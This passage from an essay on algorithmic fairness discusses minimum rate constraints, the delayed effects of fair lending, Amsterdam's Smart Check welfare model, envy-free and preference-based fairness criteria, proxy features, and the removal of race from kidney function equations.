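Perhaps the method is at fault and not parity itself, since demographic parity does not require the lender to take anything away from A. Mittelstadt and colleagues largely agree, and they see nothing wrong with using parity measures to diagnose a problem. For choosing a model, they propose starting with the harm and limiting it in every group. If the harm is too few approvals, every group must have at least a stated approval rate, and if it is missed cancers, at least a stated true positive rate. They call this a minimum rate constraint. A developer gains nothing by lowering anyone's rate, because that does not help any group reach the minimum.

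They tried this on the income data, where the original model gave women far fewer favourable predictions than men. A standard parity method raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. A floor set at the women's new rate gave women the same increase and left the men's rate alone, so the men's loss under the standard method had done nothing for women. A higher floor brought women all the way up to the men's original rate. This cost more accuracy than the standard method did. (Mittelstadt and colleagues mainly present results on the data used for training, so these establish that levelling up is possible, but not how well it would work on new applicants.)

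Poe and El Mestari argue in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that every method must involve some loss of this kind. If two groups really differ in the outcome that a model predicts, making their approval rates more alike makes the decisions less accurate, even with better data. They conclude that machine learning is least useful where the gaps are largest, because a simple quota could do the same job. Their claim about accuracy is clearly true of our lender, which could not raise B's approvals to 64 without many more defaults.

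A failed loan can leave the borrower with debts and a damaged credit record, so the case for erring on the side of more positives is weaker than in cancer screening, where a false alarm usually means an unnecessary scan. If the lender had to approve at least 64% of each group, B would get at least 26 more failed loans. A requirement to approve at least 80% of good borrowers in each group would change nothing, because the lender already does so. Minimum rate constraints prevent needless losses to A, but someone still has to work out which decisions benefit B.

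### What happens after the loan

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this problem by following borrowers for one step after the decision. In their model, repaying a loan raises a person's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. Suppose that repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. Someone whose chance of repaying is ρ can then expect a loan to change their score by

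75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

A loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two in three. At present, B receives 32 loans, which raise 24 borrowers' scores and lower 8, so the average score of B's 100 applicants rises by 6 points. With 64 loans, B would have equal access to credit, but at most 30 of the loans would be repaid and the average score would fall by at least 28.5 points.

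Liu and colleagues describe the general pattern with an outcome curve, which plots the change in a group's average score against the share of the group that gets loans. The lender approves the safest applicants first, so the curve initially rises. As applicants become riskier, it flattens, then falls, and may drop below zero. A lender that only wants profit stops on the rising part, so it never lowers the group's average score. This assumes that the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than a borrower needs to expect a higher score. The assumption is plausible because a bank loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults and earns only interest if the borrower repays.

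Demographic parity makes the lender approve a larger share of group B. A small increase raises B's scores by more than the profit-seeking lender would, but a larger one can leave them unchanged, and a still larger one can lower them. Equal opportunity can have any of these effects too. Liu and colleagues found that it can even reduce lending to B if the lender already approves a higher share of the borrowers who would repay in B than in the other group. This is possible when scores within B are very unequal.

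The cheaper way to comply also depends on group size. If A had 1,000 applicants in the same proportions, halving its loans at random would cost the lender 80 on the scale used earlier, while raising B's approvals would cost between 46 and 64, so the lender would now prefer to lend more to B. The cheaper option therefore gives B nothing when the two groups are the same size, but when B is a small minority, its members receive loans they cannot repay.

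Parity is more likely to help B if the lender underestimates how reliably people in B repay. Such a lender will lend them too little, so a parity rule is more likely to correct a mistake than to create one. Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping parity and choosing B's approval rate directly, to raise B's average score as much as possible without reducing the lender's profit by more than an agreed amount. That requires a good estimate of how loans affect people, which a lender may not have.

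In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) used welfare economics to study whether stricter parity constraints improve the welfare of the groups concerned. They treated a classifier's predictions as resources to be distributed, and compared the classifier to a social planner who maximizes a weighted sum of people's welfare. One can then work backwards from a set of predictions to the weights that would make them the best choice. They found that a stricter constraint can make both groups worse off, so someone who always prefers the model with the smaller gap between groups will sometimes prefer one that is worse for both.

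Researchers have since built on these founding results in two directions. One is to follow populations over many rounds of decisions. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) summarise a central finding of this work, that enforcing fairness in every round may still fail to produce fairness over the whole period, or may harm the disadvantaged group. They instead study when a fairer policy turns out better for both the lender and the borrowers.

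The answer depends on what "fairer" means. Valdrighi and colleagues compare a policy that shrinks the gap between groups with one that reduces the burden on the worst-off group, which they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. They simulated both with 500,000 applicants, drawn from the Federal Reserve's credit data for Black and white Americans. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned, so it would lend only to people with at least an 83% chance of repaying. Repayment and default changed scores by 75 and 150 points, as in the example above. People with a chance between 67% and 83% would therefore benefit from a loan, on average, but a profit-seeking lender would refuse them. (Here a refusal also cost the applicant 50 points.)

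Under the Rawlsian policy, the minimum score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to about 580, while the minimum for white applicants stayed the same. Some of the new borrowers repaid, became safer customers and saved the lender money later. For every policy that gave fairness less weight than this one, some fairer policy was better for the lender, the worst-off group or both, and worse for neither. The gap-shrinking policy also raised the minimum score for white applicants, to 700 in one case. Because white applicants were the large majority, the lender did best under this approach by ignoring fairness altogether. The results therefore give more support to helping the worse-off group than to parity.

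They also weaken Poe and El Mestari's argument somewhat, because a conflict between accuracy and equality among today's applicants may not last once the loans have changed those applicants. But gains for the lender are poor evidence of gains for borrowers. In one scenario, where scores could only fall, the lender's accuracy improved because more Black borrowers defaulted and the lender could then correctly refuse them. The simulation also covers only one round of lending, so it does not show whether the benefits would last.

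### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Evidence from live systems is scarcer, which makes a welfare project in Amsterdam valuable. The city built a model called Smart Check to decide which benefit applications to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports reported on the project with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that did not include sex, nationality or age.

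In Amsterdam's welfare fraud checks, the favourable decision is not to investigate an applicant. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city therefore chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. By another measure, the same model was worse for Dutch applicants, since 40% of its flags on them were wrong, compared with 33% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants.

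The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among past applicants who had deserved an investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities, and it did the reverse among those who had not deserved one. This weakened the link in the data between having a migration background and deserving an investigation. The method worked on earlier applications, and the city began a live pilot in mid-2023. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

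| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The bias had returned in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain why, but the pilot had fewer than 1,600 applications, so chance may have contributed. The first model was already more likely to wrongly flag parents than other applicants, and the reweighting also widened that gap, which the city had not checked.

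Smart Check also failed at the more basic task of choosing which applications to investigate. In the pilot, it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the right ones, although the city had written in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model was better than its staff at this. One likely reason is that over half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed this. The city's fairness measure would not have revealed the problem, because the shares of wrongful flags can be equal across groups and still be too high. A ceiling on wrongful flags in every group, the equivalent of Mittelstadt and colleagues' floor, would have been a better test.

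In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager wanted about another year of testing, but admitted that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

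In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to drop the experiment because they considered it disproportionate to run every applicant through a model when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Some wanted the city to deal with benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living, a problem no adjustment to Smart Check could have fixed. According to the Pulitzer Center article, bias also remained after the project ended, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

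## What does preference-based protection guarantee?

A lender can satisfy a parity rule by giving group A fewer loans, because parity compares group A's results with group B's. Preference-based protection instead compares what each group receives with what it would receive under another arrangement.

The idea comes from the economics of fair division. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. When one child cuts a cake and another chooses a slice, neither has reason to envy the other, even if one slice is bigger and the other has more icing. An *Editors' Note* to an essay by the economist Hal Varian credits the concept to Varian and Duncan Foley and adds that Dworkin's equality of resources relies heavily on it.

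### From cake to classifiers

Zafar and colleagues applied envy-freeness to groups and the rules that classify them. Write b_z(θ) for the benefit of group z under decision rule θ, which is the share of the group that θ approves. A system with its own rule θ_z for each group satisfies preferred treatment if

b_z(θ_z) ≥ b_z(θ_z′) for every pair of groups z and z′

If everyone in group A applied under group B's rule, no more of them would get loans than do now, and the same holds for group B under A's rule.

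Preferred impact has a different origin, in John Nash's bargaining problem. Two parties can divide something extra between them if they agree on how. If they cannot agree, each falls back on a fixed outcome called the disagreement point, so neither will accept less than that. Zafar and colleagues take a rule θ′ that satisfies impact parity as the disagreement point, and require that

b_z(θ) ≥ b_z(θ′) for every group z

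Zafar and colleagues illustrate both conditions with men and women and two features, one of which predicts the outcome well for women and the other for men. The most accurate single rule rejects every man. The most accurate single rule with impact parity achieves that parity by rejecting women who should have been approved, which they call a "tragedy of impact parity". Separate rules can use the feature that predicts well for each group. They approve more men and more women than the impact-parity rule does, neither group would gain by switching to the other's rule, and the decisions are more accurate overall.

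But separate rules do not always pass. Suppose a lender gives everyone a score and approves applicants from A at 75% or above, but applicants from B at 60% or above. People in A who score between 60% and 75% would get loans under B's rule, so the lender fails preferred treatment. Any system that applies two thresholds to one score also fails, unless nobody in the group with the higher threshold scores between them. In practice, preferred treatment allows different rules only if they rank people differently. Zafar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because nobody can accuse a passing system of "reverse discrimination". But someone who thinks B deserves a lower threshold, perhaps because its members went to worse schools, will consider it a defect.

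### Making the conditions trainable

A learning algorithm cannot easily use either condition as written. Group benefit counts approvals, so it stays constant under small changes to a rule until someone's decision changes, and then it jumps. This makes the problem non-convex, so an algorithm can settle on a rule that is better than all similar rules but not the best overall.

Zafar and colleagues replaced the count with a ramp function. A linear classifier turns each applicant's features x into a number θ·x, which is positive if the rule approves the applicant and larger the further the applicant is from the boundary. The ramp function max(0, θ·x) equals this number for approved applicants and zero for everyone else. Preferred treatment then becomes

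Σ max(0, θ_z·x) ≥ Σ max(0, θ_z′·x)

where both sums run over the members of group z. For preferred impact, the parity rule takes the place of θ_z′ on the right. Zafar and colleagues also replaced the count of wrong decisions with a standard convex measure of error. The result is still not a convex problem, but it has a form known as a disciplined convex-concave program, which existing heuristics can solve efficiently.

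However, the ramp function adds up margins instead of counting approvals. Suppose A's rule would approve one applicant from A by a margin of 1, while B's rule would approve five applicants from A by a margin of 0.1 each. The sums are 1 and 0.5, so the system passes the ramp test, even though four more people in A would get loans under B's rule.

### The founding experiments

Zafar and colleagues first tested their method on 20,000 artificial cases, half of which had the favourable label. They trained five classifiers. One used separate rules for the two groups and had no constraint, one used a single rule and had to satisfy impact parity, and the other three had to satisfy preferred treatment, preferred impact or both.

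| Classifier | Accuracy | Would a group gain under the other's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.87 | Group 0, from 0.16 to 0.20 |
| Parity | 0.57 | No, there is only one rule |
| Preferred treatment | 0.87 | No |
| Preferred impact | 0.76 | Group 1, from 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Both conditions | About 0.76 | No |

Parity reduced accuracy a lot here, given that tossing a coin would have scored 0.50. The parity classifier closed the gap by approving people in group 0 who had the unfavourable label and refusing people in group 1 who had the favourable one. The preferred-impact classifier made only the first kind of mistake, so it was more accurate.

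On the first dataset, preferred treatment did not reduce accuracy, but it also changed the unconstrained classifier's approval rates very little, from 16% to 20% for group 0 and from 85% to 84% for group 1. On a second artificial dataset, which needed curved decision boundaries, accuracy was 0.96 without constraints, 0.61 under parity, 0.93 under preferred treatment and 0.84 under preferred impact.

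The real data came from three sources. In the COMPAS records of 5,278 Black and white defendants, the favourable prediction was that a person would not reoffend. In the Adult dataset of 45,222 people, it was an income above $50,000. In the New York police's records of stop-and-frisk searches in 2012, it was that a pedestrian had no weapon.

In all three datasets, the unconstrained classifier left at least one group that would have done better under the other group's rule. The preferred treatment classifier removed this envy and was about as accurate as the unconstrained one, but it did not satisfy preferred impact. The preferred impact classifier was more accurate than the parity classifier on every dataset, with the largest gain on stop-and-frisk. A classifier that met both conditions was more accurate than parity on COMPAS and stop-and-frisk but slightly less accurate on Adult.

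In theory this last result should not happen. A single rule that satisfies impact parity also meets both preference conditions, so the best classifier that meets both should be at least as accurate. Zafar and colleagues suspect that it happened partly because each group's rule is trained only on that group's records and therefore has less data. The heuristics may also have missed a better solution.

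Surprisingly, the unconstrained classifier favoured Black pedestrians in the stop-and-frisk data. The police had found weapons on about 15% of the white people they stopped but only 3% of the Black people. They had also stopped 79,450 Black people and 5,419 white people. Anyone who objects to stop-and-frisk on grounds of race is likely to object to that disparity in stops, but neither preference condition accounts for it, because both apply only to people the police had already stopped.

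### What the lender can get away with

Any system that applies one rule to everyone satisfies preferred treatment, because there is no other group's rule to prefer. If the example lender uses a single rule, it satisfies the condition with its approval rates of 64% and 32%, and would still do so with rates of 64% and zero. The condition therefore does not protect against a shared rule that relies on postcodes or other features that reveal a person's group.

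Preferred impact is more demanding, but how demanding depends on the parity rule that serves as the benchmark.

| Parity benchmark | Group A (64%) | Group B (32%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 32% of each group | Better off | Equally well off | Pass |
| Approve 48% of each group | Better off | Worse off | Fail |

To pass against the second benchmark, the lender would have to make 16 more loans to B, and at most six of the new borrowers would repay. It could leave its lending to A unchanged. Preferred impact thus works like the minimum rate constraints that Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed, except that a parity rule sets the minimum. It prevents levelling down, but the minimum will be low if the benchmark comes from levelling down. The lender's cheaper route to parity is to halve A's loans, which gives a benchmark of 32%, the rate B already receives.

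Zafar and colleagues used the most accurate parity classifier they could train as their benchmark. This is a natural choice for comparing methods, but it lets the decision maker's interest in accuracy determine how much protection a group gets. A regulator would have to choose the benchmark independently and would need a reason, which envy-freeness does not provide, for choosing 48% over 32%.

### Preferring accuracy to approval

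So far, a group has preferred whichever rule approves more of its members. This makes little sense in medicine, where a patient wants a correct diagnosis, whatever it is. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, therefore defined preferences by error rates. Let R_z(h) be the error rate of model h on group z, and let h₀ be a pooled model, which learns from everyone's records and ignores group membership. If each group has its own model h_z, they require

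- rationality: R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h₀) for every group z
- envy-freeness: R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_z′) for every pair of groups z and z′

Decoupled classifiers are models trained separately on each group's records. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) studied them as a way to reach parity-type goals. Ustun and colleagues later wanted separate models only where they would benefit every group.

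Their simplest example has 604 people in group A and 600 in group B, with opposite patterns: wherever about two thirds of A have the outcome, two thirds of B do not. A pooled model follows A's pattern because A has four more people, so it misclassifies a third of A and two thirds of B. Requiring equal accuracy would give both groups an error rate of 50%, whereas separate models for the two groups reduce it to 33% in both.

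Real groups are often too small for this to work so well. Ustun and colleagues proved that the number of records sufficient to guarantee a gain grows with the inverse square of the gain seen in training, so halving the gain quadruples that number. Their procedure starts from the pooled model and splits the data by one attribute at a time, for example by sex and then by age. It then checks the candidate sets of models on fresh data and discards any set that significantly harms a group.

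On five datasets with between 4 and 12 groups each, the new method produced no significant violations on the test data. The method of Zafar and colleagues, with a separate rule for every group, produced violations on four of the five. The comparison is a little unfair, because Zafar and colleagues defined their conditions in terms of approvals and these tests counted errors. On sleep apnoea data, the new method raised one group's accuracy by 30.8 percentage points over the pooled model. On the Adult data, it widened the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups by 1.9 points, which is consistent with its aim because one group can gain while another gains more.

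Finding no significant violations is only limited evidence that a model is harmless. The procedure assumes that the model is harmless unless the data show otherwise, and small groups provide little data. It could therefore miss a real loss to a group, and this risk is greatest for the smallest groups.

Accuracy also poorly reflects what loan applicants want. Suppose a pooled model classified 65% of B correctly. A separate model that refused everyone in B would classify 70% correctly, because only 30 of the 100 applicants would repay. It would therefore satisfy rationality. Ustun and colleagues limit their proposal to settings where groups benefit from accuracy, and accept that parity suits hiring and sentencing.

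### When personal data makes predictions worse

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, used the same two conditions to audit ordinary medical models. Including sex, age or race tends to improve such models on average, but it can make them less accurate for some groups. Doctors and developers often include this information on the assumption that it can only help. In a model for sleep apnoea, adding sex and age reduced the overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but the error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

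One cause is that simple models add up the effects of separate attributes. If being young and being female are each associated with higher risk, such a model predicts the highest risk for young women, even if their true risk is low. Another cause is that developers select the model with the best overall performance, which tends to suit the largest group.

Suriyakumar and colleagues trained models on six clinical datasets. On four of them, the most common technique gave at least one group a significantly higher error rate than it should have had. No alternative technique avoided the problem on every dataset, and fixing it for one group sometimes created it for another. They also studied a model that used the records, sex and race of 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury to predict whether they would die. The model significantly harmed two groups, Black men and men whose race was recorded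 as "other". The second group's error rate would have fallen by 5.6 percentage points if its members had reported any other race.

A simple remedy is to train one additional model without the group attributes and use it for any group that the personalised model harms. The audit also gives patients a reason to answer truthfully, because when a model passes, each group gets its best expected accuracy by answering honestly. Asking someone about their HIV status would be hard to justify if the answer made their prediction less accurate.

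*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) found that decoupled classifiers worked well when groups were of similar size. But on Ham10000, a collection of skin images, they did no better than the pooled model for groups defined by sex or age, so a system that had to avoid harm used the pooled model instead. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) built a benchmark around the requirement that no group's error exceed its error under a baseline model.

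*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) tried to provide this guarantee without using sensitive attributes. Its algorithm divides people into groups and trains a model for each, so that every group prefers its own model. In its experiments, this was fairer and more accurate than methods that used the attributes. But a guarantee for the groups the algorithm finds may not hold for women or for Black patients, who may be spread across several of those groups.

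### When people want different things

Lending has one outcome that nearly all applicants want. Advertising and job matching have many, and people rank them differently. Balcan, Dick and colleagues (2019), in *Envy-Free Classification*, argue that envy-freeness belongs in such settings and should protect individuals. If u(x, h(x′)) is the value to person x of the outcomes that classifier h gives to person x′, they require

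u(x, h(x)) ≥ u(x, h(x′)) for all people x and x′

A website could then show Bob a credit card with a worse interest rate than the one it shows Alice, if Bob prefers that card for its rewards. Unlike individual fairness, this condition doesn't require a measure of how similar people are, but it does require information about their preferences. Balcan and colleagues suggest estimating these from behaviour, such as the advertisements people click on.

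They also showed that the guarantee can extend to people outside the training data. The number of people needed for training grows exponentially with the number of features for unrestricted classifiers, but a fairly small sample is enough for random mixtures of a few simple classifiers. In a simulation with ten outcomes and 100 people in the training data, envy was at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 in about 94% of pairs of new people.

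Balcan and colleagues say that their condition does not suit loans or predictions of reoffending. If everyone wants the same outcome, a refused applicant will envy an approved one, so a lender could meet the condition only by giving everyone the same chance of approval.

Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, tried to keep the benefit of envy-freeness without this consequence. They imagine a university that assigns students to interviews with three employers. Three equally qualified students each have a different favourite. Individual fairness requires that all three have similar chances of getting each interview, so it forbids giving each student the one they want most. Envy-freeness allows that, but it is violated if a much weaker student who wants one of the same employers gets no interview.

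Their solution combines the two. Let π(i) be what person i receives, d(i, j) the difference between two people for the task, and D the difference between two allocations. For every pair i and j, there must be an alternative p such that

D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j), and i likes π(i) at least as much as p

So two similar people may receive quite different things, as long as each likes what they receive at least as much as something individual fairness would have permitted. The three students can have their favourites, and the weaker student has no valid complaint. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) derives a related result from individual fairness, that people in the same relevant category will not envy each other.

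Kim and colleagues also show that preference-based protection can leave everyone worse off than identical treatment. Suppose that everyone values only outcome p, but a company earns slightly more than half a unit per person from giving out p. It earns a full unit per person from giving q to one half of the population and r to the other half. If the company must treat everyone identically, it does best by giving everyone p. Under envy-freeness or preference-informed fairness, it can give out q and r instead. Everyone then gets an outcome that is worthless to them, so nobody envies anyone else. Kim and colleagues reply that preventing discrimination and making people better off are separate goals, and that a designer can add a minimum level of welfare. This is reasonable, but the protection then comes from the added minimum rather than from either fairness condition.

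### Whose preferences count?

Group benefit may not reflect what individual members want. If A's rule would give group B 30 loans, a rule that gives B 32 passes preferred treatment, even if it refuses most of the people in B whom A's rule would have approved. Gajane and Pechenizkiy add that some members of a group may not want the outcome that most of them want. More approvals are also not always better for borrowers, and group benefit counts even loans that end in default. Zafar and colleagues' alternative definition counts approvals only among people with the favourable label, which deals with the problem of defaults but not with the differences between individual members.

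Zafar and colleagues suggest that future work could require every individual in a group to prefer its arrangement. For yes-or-no decisions, this brings back something close to treatment parity. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) calls an algorithm envy-free if no individual would want to change groups before being classified. If an applicant from group A and an applicant from group B have identical features, the first must do at least as well under A's rule as under B's, and the second at least as well under B's rule as under A's. Both conditions hold only if the two rules treat them equally well. Group preferences leave room for separate rules because they allow some individuals to do worse than they would under the other group's rule.

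Another objection concerns where preferences come from. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people come to want less because they have had little, or stop wanting what they have learned not to expect. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a website can show either a well-paid technology job or children's toys. Their condition lets it show toys to a qualified parent who prefers them. But if years of discouragement have led many qualified mothers to ignore such job advertisements, a system that learns from clicks will show these mothers fewer of them, and they will not envy the people who see more.

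This objection is weaker against preferred treatment and preferred impact, because Zafar and colleagues assume, without asking anyone, that every group wants more favourable decisions. Low expectations therefore cannot reduce what a group is owed. Discouragement can still affect the result indirectly, because group benefit counts only the people who apply.

The best defence of systems that rely on expressed wishes is that ignoring those wishes also harms people. Kim and colleagues point out that if everyone must receive similar outcomes, a decision maker may choose what the majority likes. They concede that fairness may sometimes require going against people's preferences, but leave those cases aside. They also warn that a system may estimate a minority's preferences less accurately. A minimum level of welfare would not solve the problem of adaptation if the designer measured welfare by the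 same preferences. A minimum share of job advertisements would solve it, but some people would be shown advertisements they really do not want.

### Is freedom from envy the right test?

Economists were arguing over whether the absence of envy amounts to fairness long before Zafar and colleagues borrowed the concept. Holcombe (1997), in *Absence of envy does not imply fairness*, called equating the two "fundamentally flawed". Berliant, Dunz and Thomson replied in *On the Fairness Literature* that two decades of research had already dealt with these concerns. Holcombe responded that his article had claimed only what its title stated.

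Holcombe is right about that narrow claim, as the classifiers above show. A company can give everyone something worthless without causing envy, and a lender that applies one rule to everyone satisfies preferred treatment whatever the rule is. Gajane and Pechenizkiy cite Holcombe for the further claim that freedom from envy is not necessary for fairness. The example of the student with poor grades who envies a better-qualified one supports this claim for individuals, but it is more controversial for groups. If a university sets a lower threshold for applicants from bad schools, the other applicants would gain from having that threshold applied to them. Whether their envy counts against the policy depends on whether the university should compensate for bad schools.

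Kolm (1996), in *Playing Fair with Fairness*, defends the principle better, arguing that it matters mainly because it coincides with a basic form of equal liberty and is only indirectly connected with the feeling of envy. If everyone can choose from the same options, nobody will prefer what another person chose, since they could have chosen it too. Preferred treatment seems attractive for the same reason, because each group fares as well as if it had been free to pick its rule. But B has no say in which rules the lender offers and can only compare them.

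How much envy-freeness requires therefore depends on what people are allowed to compare. Zafar and colleagues compare decision rules, whereas Dworkin applied the test to the resources people have to live their lives. If the lender judges everyone by one rule, B's applicants have no reason to envy the rule applied to A, but they may have good reason to envy A's more secure jobs.

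## Should a model be allowed to use race, sex or disability?

Nobody can compare how groups A and B fare without knowing who belongs to which. Yet a common first thought about discrimination is that a lender shouldn't know an applicant's race at all. These ideas conflict less than they seem to, because a lender can use a sensitive attribute at three separate points:

- In training, the learning algorithm sees each past borrower's group while it searches for a rule.
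- In the decision, the finished rule takes a new applicant's group into account, for example by applying a different threshold to each group.
- In checking, someone compares the results by group after the model has made its decisions.

A lender can do any of these without the others. For instance, it could keep data on race in a separate file that only its auditors open.

| | Training | Decision | Checking |
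|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
| Impact parity | Needs, unless the decision uses it | Permits | Needs |
| Preference-based protection | Needs for separate rules | Needs for separate rules | Needs, except for preferred treatment under a single rule |
| Substantive equality | Permits | Permits, sometimes needs | Needs |

Unawareness permits use in training because, as Gajane and Pechenizkiy define it, it concerns only the prediction process. A stricter version would keep the attribute out of training too. Impact parity needs the attribute somewhere, since an algorithm cannot equalise rates between groups it cannot tell apart, except by luck. Zafar and colleagues' group-conditional classifiers have to know which rule to apply to whom. Someone who aims at substantive equality might prefer to know about an applicant's school or job security, for which race is only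 a rough guide, but would still need group records to see whether the gap between groups was closing. (The law sets its own limits on using and collecting these attributes.)

Disability is the clearest case where a decision may need to take the attribute into account. An employer who scores every candidate on a telephone interview does not help a deaf candidate by ignoring their deafness.

### Why other features give the attribute away

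Removing a sensitive attribute leaves behind its proxies, the features that reveal it, such as postcodes. One proxy may reveal little, but a model can combine dozens. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, describe the extreme case. Suppose one can work out an applicant's group z from the other features x, so that z = g(x). Any rule f(x, z) then has a twin

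f(x, g(x))

which never takes z as an input and makes exactly the same decisions. A lender that wanted to turn away everyone in B could use the twin and still satisfy unawareness.

Lipton and colleagues focused mainly on well-meant models. Several researchers had designed algorithms that use the attribute in training to bring the groups' approval rates closer together, but produce a rule that does not take it as an input. This seems to offer both impact parity and treatment parity, but it causes problems when the other features only partly reveal a person's group.

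To show this, Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates and employers who had hired purely on work experience. Men averaged about 11 years of experience and women about 5, so the employers had hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which had not affected hiring. Lipton and colleagues then applied one of these algorithms, an earlier method by Zafar and colleagues. The resulting model nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by scoring long-haired candidates higher. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience and hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

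Nobody would knowingly give a hiring model data on hair, but the same thing happened with real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The faculty had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so Lipton and colleagues created discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features predicted sex poorly. Given one man and one woman, a model using them would identify the woman only 59% of the time. The parity method changed 43 students' decisions from admission to rejection, including those of 5 women whose other features looked more typical of men.

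Five women is a small number, and the discrimination was artificial. But a method meant to help women should not reject any woman for resembling a man, and Lipton and colleagues proved that separate thresholds avoid the problem without any further loss of accuracy. A lender that wants to narrow a gap in approval rates loses least by approving the refused applicants in B who are most likely to repay, and refusing the approved applicants in A who are least likely to. To do this, it ranks people within each group and moves each group's threshold. Nobody then overtakes a better-qualified member of their own group, and the lender can keep every existing approval in B. On the admissions data, the parity method could raise women's admission rate to at most 78% of men's. Separate thresholds raised it to nearly 100%, and the loss of accuracy grew by less than one per cent.

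The proof assumes that the lender knows everyone's true chance of repaying, which it never does. Separate thresholds also openly hold people to different standards, and they usually fail the test of preferred treatment. Someone can coherently object to them on principle, but it is harder to do so while accepting the hidden version, which also favours people for seeming to belong to B, only less accurately.

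A model that pursues parity without using sex as an input can also reinforce the pattern it is supposed to correct. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a model may reach parity in admissions by favouring sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human–computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. A woman who applied to work on machine learning would then be at a disadvantage because she chose a field that fewer women choose.

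### Taking race out of the kidney equation

Medicine provides evidence both for removing race from a formula and for keeping it. Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The estimate, called eGFR, falls as the kidneys fail. Studies had found higher creatinine levels in Black people, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*. Two widely used equations therefore multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159 or 1.210, as HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports.

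In the United States, patients can start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls below 20. The race coefficient multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159, so an estimate of 18 became 20.9, and the patient had to wait until the unadjusted figure fell to about 17.3. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold sooner without the coefficient. The commonly used estimates also corresponded poorly with directly measured kidney function, which weakens the argument that race was included for accuracy.

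The national transplant network, OPTN, banned race-based equations from its policies on July 27, 2022. The ban did not help Black patients who had already joined the waiting list late, so in 2023 the network required transplant programmes to review their lists and credit Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost because of the old equations.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy using records of 181,314 transplant candidates, 31% of them Black. According to HCPLive, 21,119 candidates received a credit, with a median of 1.7 years. When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval, 3.5 to 7.0). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 7,484 of the credited candidates had received a kidney by the end of the study period.

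Transplants among all other candidates did not change significantly, but the policy may still have harmed some of them, because kidneys are scarce and moving one person up the list moves others down. An outside commentator took the result as a sign that the policy had harmed nobody, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.8 transplants per 1,000 listings to a gain of 0.7, and a small loss spread over a large group is hard to detect. Any such loss would be fair if the credited candidates should have been higher on the list all along.

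These results measure the effect of the credits but leave out patients whom the old equations kept off the list altogether. Missing records also limited the remedy. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients who were eligible for a credit at one hospital. Only 109 received one, and the hospital lacked the necessary old laboratory results for 104 of the others.

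The equation no longer included race, but the repair still required knowing each patient's race. A hospital that had deleted race from its files in 2022 could not have identified the patients it owed time.

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how a growing number of other specialties and institutions have since moved away from race-based tools.

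### Putting race into a cancer prediction

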